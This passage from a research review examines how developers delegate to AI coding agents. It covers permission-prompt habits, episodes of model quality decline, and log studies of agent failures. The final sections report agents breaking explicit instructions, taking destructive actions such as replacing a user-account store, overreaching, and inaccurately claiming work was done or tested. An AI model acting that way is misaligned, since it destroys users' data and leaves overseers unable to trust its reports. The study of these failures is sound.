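The answers describe what people would accept, which may differ from what they do. Three language models sorted the answers, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the classifications. The researchers dropped 412 people whose written answers had too little detail to classify. All participants worked for a company that encourages AI use.

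Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 1,100 people. Sixty percent said they block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

### Developers differ more than tasks do

A list of tasks suited to AI is a poor guide to what a particular developer will delegate. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, respondents rated how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But 12% supervised agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning.

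Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities. So some developers give agents more freedom than others do, almost regardless of the activity.

The activity may still matter to individual developers. If one developer lets an agent work freely on testing but not on design, and another does the reverse, the activity matters to both, but testing and design have the same average rating. Such differences fall into the remaining 70.3% of the variation, along with measurement error and anything else the survey didn't capture.

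In the Microsoft data, how much AI autonomy developers accepted also seemed to depend heavily on the individual. The type of work and the other factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explained about 7% of the variation. Accounting for unmeasured differences between developers raised this to 49%.

Developers who had more experience with AI tools or were more comfortable with risk accepted more autonomy from AI. Years of building software made no detectable difference. Using AI may make people more willing to delegate, or those already willing may use it more. Disappointed users may also have stopped early and so gained little experience.

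### Distrust and other reasons

One way to tell whether users keep a task because they distrust AI is to ask if they would delegate it to an agent that never made mistakes. One Microsoft developer would be "happy for AI to take over code review if it's capable," so a capable enough agent would remove that objection. Another refused to hand over coding because they enjoyed it, which a more accurate agent wouldn't change.

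*AI Where It Matters* (2025), an earlier study of what developers want from AI, found a similar mixture of motives. One participant wrote that AI "should not replace tasks that allow us to become better engineers." Another complained that it "frequently hallucinates with absolute certainty." A third didn't trust it to keep sensitive information secure, which is a separate concern because an agent could write perfect code and still leak data. The two studies are probably not independent, because both contain a nearly identical answer about high-stakes decisions.

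Wanting to learn can be a good reason to do a task by hand even if the agent would do it well. In the first row of the decision table, delegating with a check saves 28 minutes. Doing the task by hand is still better if the developer learns enough from it to save more than 28 minutes later, perhaps by checking the agent's next change to the same code more quickly. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers who hand over too much may approve work they no longer understand well enough to judge.

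Developers who must answer for the result have more to lose from an agent's mistakes, so their reluctance to delegate is partly distrust. But some people also think that a person should make certain decisions however good the AI is. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), based on a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, describes a pattern of "bounded delegation," in which developers hand over routine overhead and keep the craft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, likewise reports that developers would delegate mundane tasks but prefer to control creative and complex ones.

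Most surveys cover only the tasks people keep for themselves, so they don't show how often people take back a task after the AI has let them down. The most direct evidence comes from *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a small study in which seven developers described giving AI more autonomy once it had proven reliable on a kind of task, and less when it made mistakes.

### When an organization refuses

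Sometimes users don't get to choose. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28% agreed that their company's IT or security team had strict rules against their using agents.

Some open-source projects, which often accept code from volunteers, also refuse contributions written with AI. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned them in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, ethics and quality. QEMU, a program that lets one type of computer imitate another, adopted a similar policy in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the legal status of AI output made that uncertain. Of these concerns, only quality is about how well the AI does the work.

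A project may have reason to restrict AI contributions even if AI saves contributors time, because someone else has to check the work. With the numbers in the first row of the decision table, ten contributors who each submit an agent's unchecked work spend 50 minutes in total. Maintainers then spend 150 minutes checking it, and on average three of the ten contributions are wrong. The maintainers might reasonably prefer to receive fewer contributions, each already checked by the person submitting it.

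### Developers who won't work without AI

Some developers, by contrast, have been reluctant to work without AI. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in which open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason.

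This doesn't show that most developers refuse to work without AI. Holding back some tasks is much milder than refusing to work, and METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

In METR's study from early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later experiment, ten developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. The later experiment's results are hard to interpret because developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so METR suspects the true benefit is larger.

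Users can want to use AI and still keep some work away from it. One developer surveyed by Huang and colleagues wrote that there was "no way I'll EVER go back to coding by hand," yet none of the 99 respondents considered agents suitable for working completely on their own. One of METR's participants avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Doing such a task by hand would take 18 extra hours, while fixing a typo by hand takes almost no extra time.

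## Do users who say they distrust AI act on it?

Users who say they distrust AI often don't act on it, at least when an agent asks for permission. Developers approve nearly everything agents ask to do, and those who know about past accidents don't seem to check the requests more closely than others. Their worries may be sincere, because people can supervise an agent without reading its permission prompts.

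*From Delegation to Action Approval* offers the most direct comparison of worries and habits, because it asked the same 203 agent users how they review code, how they approve actions and what concerns them. It didn't ask whether they trust agents, so their concerns have to serve as a proxy for distrust.

### Who was left in the survey

The researchers recruited participants for five weeks in August and September 2026. They received 492 submissions through social media posts and referrals, and 91 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants earned $6 for a valid response, which may have attracted people who only wanted the money. The researchers removed 122 submissions for problems such as duplicate answers or failed attention checks, and another 251 that took under 13 minutes. They then reviewed 38 suspicious responses by hand and removed seven. One contained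 an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", presumably pasted from a chatbot.

This screening kept 87% of the Prolific submissions but only 25% of the others. It probably removed some honest people who work quickly. But the main results were in the same direction in both groups, so the screening is unlikely to have produced them.

A bigger problem is that respondents described their own habits. People may not remember prompts they barely read, and "often" can mean different things to different people. The survey also left out anyone who had already given up on agents.

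### Careful with code, less careful with permissions

Survey respondents reported how often they approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. These included running destructive commands and reading passwords and other secrets.

| Group | Often approve at least one kind without close review |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% |
| Carefully review most or all code | 61% |
| Review code less carefully | 67% |
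| Know of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% |
| Know of none | 43% |

These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because one kind of action out of seven is enough to count. The share for any single kind was much lower, from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly better at reviewing the AI's actions. However, developers who inspected diffs (the line-by-line differences between old and new code) were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

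The result for people who knew of an incident or concerning practice is more surprising. After adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they were recruited, the researchers still found that aware developers had 2.76 times the odds of often approving actions without close review. Among unaware developers, 20 of 46 (43%) did so often, which gives odds of 0.77. Multiplying by 2.76 gives odds of 2.12 for aware developers, or a probability of 68%, about 1.6 times that of the unaware group. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.32 to 5.78.

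A one-off survey can't establish whether knowing about an incident makes developers careless or whether something else explains the link. Developers who approve things carelessly may know about more incidents because they have more of them. People who use agents for more ambitious work may both see more problems and face more prompts, and the adjustment doesn't account for that. Those who follow security closely may also be more willing to admit their own lapses.

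The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action. Some of them may work in test environments where mistakes are harmless, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Developers with greater concerns were more likely to take certain privacy measures, such as removing sensitive details from their prompts. But they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

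### What happens at a permission prompt

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published this figure to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

A high approval rate for permission prompts is weak evidence that users don't act on their distrust. If one request in 100 is harmful, a user who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will still approve 99% of them.

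Anthropic also reports a direct test of attention, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer at work. Part of the decline could also be because the testers who clicked fastest may have been the ones who reached 50 prompts. Even so, people with their own data at risk would have to be several times as attentive for the prompts to protect them much.

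Many users have set up their tools to show fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% excludes actions that never produce a prompt, so users let through more than that figure suggests.

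### More freedom, but more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than newer users, but also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

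Anthropic explains the rise in interruptions by saying that new users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests that the switch to automatic approval can't easily explain the whole rise. The calculation assumes that the interruption rate in each mode stays the same as users gain experience, and that sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. To get from 5% to 9%, users would then have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users may also be interrupting more for other reasons. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks.

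The Decoder, a news site, calls the rise in interruptions slight. Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns, and nobody can tell from the logs whether they were watching during the others.

The comparison also leaves out disappointed users who quit early, as surveys of current users do, and this makes experienced users look more trusting. Because manual approval was the default, some of the shift may just be people finding a setting they already wanted.

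### Do people notice how their work has changed?

People can misjudge their own habits, so an honest survey answer can still be wrong. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs from 800 developers' code editors with a survey on how AI had changed developers' work. The logs run from October 2022 to October 2024, before agents were common. Half of the 800 developers regularly used an AI assistant made by JetBrains, and the other half never used it.

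| Activity | Monthly change, AI users | Monthly change, non-users | Survey respondents who noticed an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% (editing their code) |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% (using outside code) |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% (switching context) |

AI users' typing also increased more, by 587 characters a month compared with 75 for non-users. They made about one additional deletion for every six additional characters, compared with one for every ten among non-users. The extra deletions could be AI suggestions that developers accepted and later removed, which would be a form of checking that few people think to mention in a survey.

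But the 62 survey respondents were not the developers in the logs, so the study can't show that anyone misjudged their own work. One respondent said in an interview that they "triple-check" anything AI has done, but the study has no log of that person's work to compare with the claim.

The study's selection rules may also exaggerate the difference between the two groups. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, while non-users only needed some activity at the start and end of the two years. A developer who stopped programming for the summer of 2024 could therefore be counted as a non-user but not as an AI user. This alone would make AI users' activity appear to grow faster.

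A randomized trial gives better evidence that people can misjudge AI's effects. In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

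The developers could choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed. Their decision to use it fit their beliefs, so the problem was in those beliefs and not in a failure to act on them.

In METR's follow-up to the 2025 study that found a slowdown, 47 newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these data unreliable, partly because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment had no group without AI, but such a large gain between two models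 makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current tools.

Doubts about self-reports have lasted longer. Respondents to a METR survey from May 2026 thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the trial had been.

### Why approve what you worry about?

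Habituation, where people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, has the most direct support. It fits the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. It would also explain why knowing about an incident doesn't help, since a warning doesn't help people who have stopped reading. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, so they are evidently willing to say no, at least when the agent shows them something they want to read.

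The evidence on deadlines is less direct. Half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, though the correlation was only 0.21. Both results concern code, and the survey didn't measure workload, so these findings may not explain how people respond to permission prompts.

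Employer pressure can explain why people use an agent they distrust. One respondent complained that AI was adding more work than it solved, but said "we are very pressured to use it." Pressure to use AI doesn't explain why someone would skip reading a prompt, unless the employer also expects them to produce more than they can properly supervise.

Skipping prompts can also be sensible. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds and one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous. A user then spends more than eight hours reading for each dangerous command they catch. That is too long to spend preventing the loss of an hour's work, but well worth it to stop a company's customer records from being deleted. A sensible user would therefore read some prompts carefully and ignore others. Developers seem to do this to some extent, since they were least likely to approve requests to read secrets without checking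 them.

Users may also be checking the work at a different point. In the survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The code may have been worse or reviewers may have been stricter, but in either case people were checking the code during review.

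Watching and reviewing are poor substitutes for reading a prompt when the damage is immediate, though. An agent can delete a database before anyone can press stop, and a reviewer who reads the code the next day may find no trace of the command. Respondents mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%). Only 34% cited a risky command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If they had deliberately moved their checking elsewhere, at least some of those safeguards would probably be more common among them.

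Habit and good sense probably both play a part, and a sensible choice can turn into a habit. A developer may reasonably stop reading requests to run the tests, then a month later approve a request to delete a folder without noticing the difference.

### What acceptance and silence say about trust

An approval is weak evidence of trust because distrustful users also approve most requests. Suppose a user who trusts an agent approves 99% of its requests, and one who distrusts it approves 95%. The trusting user is then only 1.04 times as likely to approve a given request, while the distrustful user is five times as likely to reject it.

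A long run of approvals should be more informative than a single approval if users judge each request separately. In that case, the trusting user would approve 100 requests in a row about 37% of the time, and the distrustful user only about 0.6% of the time. But a user who has stopped reading will approve all 100 whatever they think of the agent, so a long run may be a sign of habit.

When a user doesn't follow up on an answer, it is just as hard to tell whether they trust it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. After the other two thirds, a scientist may have been satisfied, checked the answer in the laboratory,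 or given up on it, and the chat would look the same in each case.

Interruptions are more visible, but they don't always show distrust either. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Acceptance is better evidence of trust when the user has a real decision to make and something to lose. Even a developer who switches off permission checks for a whole session may not trust the agent at all if it is working in a disposable copy of the project, with no passwords and no access to live data.

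## When have user complaints exposed faults that the makers' tests missed?

In August and September 2025, and again in spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude had become worse. Both times, the company eventually found faults that its own tests had missed. In between, a similar wave of complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, led to the discovery of several small problems but no large one. A public complaint is a much clearer sign of dissatisfaction than a missing follow-up question, but it is still weak evidence that the assistant has changed.

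### What researchers have learned from forums

Most forum studies count what people complain about. In *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026) collected 14,714 posts from Cursor's official forum, dated between August 2023 and November 2025. They identified topics by reading 1,000 posts and had a language model label the rest. The model also classified 45% of the posts as negative and 18% as positive, and it agreed with a human check 81% of the time. Negative posts about the interface (649) and billing (545) outnumbered those about unreliable agents, such as ones that got stuck in loops or ignored instructions (319). *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) likewise found that users of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, mostly discuss the practical side of running AI tools.

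These numbers don't measure how often the tools fail, because people file bug reports when something goes wrong. In the bug report section of the Cursor forum, 98% of posts were negative.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared the mood before and after each new model in 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities. The share of negative posts rose by 10 percentage points after GPT-5 and by 6 after Claude 4.1, and in both cases more people wrote that performance had declined. After Claude 4.1, many of these posts concerned a fault that Anthropic had acknowledged. After GPT-5, people were also angry that OpenAI had removed an older model they had built into their work or become attached to. A surge of posts about decline can therefore follow a fault, a deliberate change or both.

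Few studies measure what users do after an AI assistant disappoints them. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) comes fairly close. It labeled 1,154 developer posts about low-quality AI output by theme, and ways to counter such output came up 226 times.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user reported running the same job 4, 8 or even 12 times in parallel to get one usable result. Others had switched to competing tools. In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a user had gone back to two older models for difficult work and kept GPT-5.5 for simple tasks. People who suspected that Claude Code was thinking too little advised each other to raise its reasoning setting and keep sessions short.

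A workaround can succeed even if the user is wrong about the cause. The user who ran parallel attempts estimated that two thirds of tasks failed. If failures are independent, at least one of four attempts will succeed 80% of the time, and at least one of twelve 99%. This would be true whether Codex had recently become worse or had always been that unreliable.

### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

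Anthropic describes the first episode in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other could exclude the most likely next token when a model generated text.

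On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the routing error much more common. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company did not immediately connect the two. By August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed the first fixes between September 2 and 4 and announced on September 8 that it had resolved two issues. The next day, a developer wrote in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), "No, we weren't imagining it." The full explanation came on September 17.

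Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

A benchmark can miss a fault like this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, and sending a request to the wrong server halves that chance. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.3 points, while random variation typically moves it by about 2 points. Even if 16% were misrouted, the score would fall by only 5.6 points.

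About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so some users could have a much worse session than the average suggests while most had no trouble.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The second episode is harder to work out because the changes overlapped with the company's replies. The dates come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

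| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Anthropic launches Opus 4.6, which decides for itself how long to reason |
| March 4 | Anthropic lowers Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium |
| March 26 | An update makes the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions |
| April 2 | Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, publishes an analysis of her team's logs |
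| April 6 | Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replies and points to the February and March 4 changes |
| April 7 | Anthropic reverses the March 4 change |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the March 26 fault |
| April 16 | Anthropic tells the agent to write less, which makes its code worse |
| April 20 | Anthropic removes that instruction |
| April 23 | Anthropic publishes its explanation |

Anthropic's tests had detected the effect of the March 4 change. They showed slightly lower quality and much shorter waits at medium effort, which the company considered a good trade, but users disagreed.

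The other two changes did get past the tests. The March 26 fault passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction to write less went through weeks of testing without any sign of harm. When Anthropic later used a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

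Laurenzo had Claude analyze 6,852 of the team's session files. Until February 12, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit. This fell to 2.8 between February 13 and March 7, and to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. A colleague had written a script to flag phrases the agent used when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility. The script flagged such phrases 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before then.

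Anthropic's explanation doesn't fit these figures well. Most of the fall in reading came in the second period, and 19 of its 23 days were before the March 4 change. The third period ended before the March 26 fault. That leaves only the lower default effort as an explanation, and Laurenzo reported that no effort setting had fixed the agent's tendency to stop early or take the easiest route.

The February change is another possible cause. Cherny acknowledged on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the new system sometimes did no reasoning on turns where the agent made things up. Anthropic's later explanation doesn't list this among the causes. The team itself also sent about 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, partly because it was deliberately running more agents at once. So the logs are good evidence that the agents behaved differently, but much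 weaker evidence of why.

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concludes that the complaints were "grounded in real problems." But Fortune (2026) quotes a user who doubted that Anthropic had resolved everything. The doubt was reasonable, given the gap between the logs and the explanation.

### The Codex complaints of 2025

Complaints about Codex grew after OpenAI launched its new GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. The user who started the thread on OpenAI's forum claimed to have written more than 300,000 lines of solid code with Codex in August, but now could not track down one persistent bug.

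Neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown a decline, but the company assigned a team to investigate. The team tested versions of the software going back to 0.40, reviewed more than 100 code changes, and looked for links between the hardware that served users and whether they kept using Codex. On October 31, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no conclusive large issue that would explain a consistent decline.

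OpenAI did find smaller problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A fault that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarized a long conversation to free up space, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Users were connecting Codex to more outside tools, while OpenAI's tests favored simpler setups. Some people may have had worse results because they were using Codex differently.

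This investigation doesn't prove that the complaints were wrong, because OpenAI was investigating its own product and its tests could have missed a fault. But it is a useful contrast to the Claude cases, where users made similar complaints.

### Why forums raise false alarms

People can become harder to please even if a model stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or reject both as bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions were fixed.

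In the 14 pairs of models that visitors judged often in both years, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher, as far as researchers could track them by network address. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model of a pair won about as often at the end as at the start. Visitors may have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws. They may also have asked harder questions, although adjusting for the prompts' recorded difficulty made little difference.

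So someone who complains that an assistant has become worse may be right about its mistakes but wrong to think they are new. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned this kind of habituation as a possible explanation for the Claude Code complaints a week before Anthropic published the causes. Habituation probably contributed, but there were also real faults.

Bad luck also produces complaints. If an agent fails 20% of the time, a user who gives it ten tasks a day has about a 3.3% chance of seeing at least five fail. Among 100,000 such users, about 3,300 will see this on any given day, even if the agent hasn't changed. If the failure rate rises to 25%, the number grows to about 7,800. A sudden doubling of complaints could therefore reveal a fairly small decline in the agent's reliability.

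Imitation can also double complaints without any change in the agent, if a popular thread or news story makes disappointed users twice as likely to post. The Codex thread has replies such as "Me too" and one from a user glad not to be the only one. These people may have had the same problem, or may have started blaming ordinary failures on a decline they had just read about. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also warn that the same people post repeatedly and that discussion comes in bursts, so posts can't be counted as independent reports.

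Satisfied users have little reason to post. One person in the Codex thread wrote that it worked "insanely well" for them, but such replies were rare. On Reddit, posts about Anthropic's models were also more often negative in communities devoted to Claude (37%) than elsewhere (29%), perhaps because people go to those communities for help.

### What turns a complaint into evidence

Anthropic credits its 2026 fixes to users who sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online. With such an example, an engineer can run the same request with and without a suspected change. Anthropic found the harm done by its instruction to write less in much the same way, by removing lines from the agent's standing instructions and testing again.

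Details about the session help even when nobody can repeat the failure. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that handled it. The satisfied user in the Codex thread asked the others for details that a post saying Codex "is degrading" leaves out: which model they were using, where they ran it, how large their project was, and whether it hung or produced bad code.

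Dated logs protect against faulty memory and, to some extent, against users' rising expectations, because software counts the files an agent reads the same way every month. But an agent may read fewer files either because it has become less thorough or because its new tasks need less reading. Laurenzo's case would have been stronger if the team had also rerun some tasks from January.

Rerunning old tasks takes patience because small samples are noisy. In early 2026, qwesr123, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, pointed to an independent tracker that showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% in Claude Code's benchmark accuracy over a month. If an agent normally solves 60% of 50 tasks a day, chance typically moves its daily score by about 7 points, enough to hide a four-point drop. Over a month of 1,500 attempts, chance moves the average by only about 1.3 points.

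If people judge the results, they should also judge answers from a fixed model, one that cannot have changed, such as a model running from a saved copy. Of the 18 fixed models that Chen and colleagues examined individually, 17 seemed to be getting significantly worse. When the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on the other fixed models, only three still seemed to be getting significantly worse.

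## Which failures appear in users' corrections but not in benchmark scores?

When developers correct a coding agent, it is usually because the agent broke an instruction, misunderstood a request or misreported its own work. Benchmarks that test only the finished code miss most of these failures because they include no user for the agent to disobey or misinform. The best evidence comes from session logs, not forum posts.

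### How researchers count corrected failures

Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They counted a failure, which they call an episode of misalignment, when an agent departed from what the developer had asked for, or evidently meant, and the developer objected in the chat.

GPT-5.4 read every session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the same model compared each one with the messages it quoted, and kept 16,118. In about two fifths of the discarded episodes, the model had mostly criticized behavior that the developer never complained about. In the rest, it had blamed the agent for something that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as skipping a step that may have happened outside the chat. Two people then reviewed 200 of the episodes that were kept and judged 93% of them to be genuine.

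### Seven kinds of failure

The mix of failures differs between developers who use an agent inside a code editor and those who use one in a terminal, where they type commands.

| Failure | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
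| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Failed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes fit more than one category.

Many broken constraints concern how the agent should work. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers had required. One of the worst cases began with a request for help with passwordless login. The agent made a change to the cloud settings that replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer complained angrily that this had destroyed user data. The agent then made another change that would have deleted the accounts again. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of broken constraints to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received.

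When an agent misreads a user's intent, it has usually made a plausible guess. One developer asked whether a website could split its memes into pages. The agent built a page that kept loading more memes as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. In 44% of the episodes of misread intent, the request left out something important. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral," in which the agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains further, and the agent then misunderstands something else.

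In most inaccurate self-reports, such as the false claim about "task 211", the agent says that work is done, tested or working when it is not. In 28% of inaccurate self-reports, the agent had also broken a constraint. For example, an agent reported that it had met a developer's condition when the log showed it had not.

The other four kinds are closer to ordinary technical mistakes:

- **Faulty code:** A developer asked for more tests, and the agent added one that expected a function to return 1961. The function returned 1936, so the test failed.
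- **Wrong diagnosis:** A build failed because of problems in certain files. The agent replied that those files no longer existed and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service, but the next build reported the same problems.
- **Overreach:** A developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the shape of the whole presentation, which the developer had wanted in landscape all along.
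- **Failed command:** An agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of the Windows command line didn't accept.

The higher share of broken constraints in terminals may be because developers tend to hand over larger jobs there, which gives an agent more chances to break a rule. But the two groups also used different agents, so the study can't isolate the effect of the terminal.

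### What the failures cost

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 of the 16,118 episodes, including the one with the user accounts, caused damage that was hard to reverse. These ratings, which a model assigned, are the least reliable part of the study because they matched the human reviewers' ratings only 64% of the time. Even so, serious damage was clearly rare among the failures developers reported, partly because developers often stopped the agent before a mistake could spread.

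Only 9.3% of the episodes were visibly resolved in the chat. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer's correction in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study counts an episode only if the developer objects. Any mistake that an agent fixes before then is missing from the data.

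Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about the work and the agent admitted the problem. Dealing with it took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the gaps before each user message, when the user may have been reading the reply or testing the program.

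### How often do agents misreport their work?

Estimates range from under 2% to more than a third, mainly because researchers count different things. The lowest comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, counted only severe cases.

| Study | What counts | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim in a work report | 37% of 435 reports |
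| Tang and colleagues | A misreport that the developer objected to | About 18 per 100 sessions |
| Transluce | A severe overstatement of success | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |

The 37% includes reports with small errors. In one case outside that sample, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. A miscount like this makes a report "unfaithful" just as a false claim about a live system does, so the figure doesn't mean that developers should throw away a third of all reports. But 100 of the 435 reports contained at least two false or unsupported claims.

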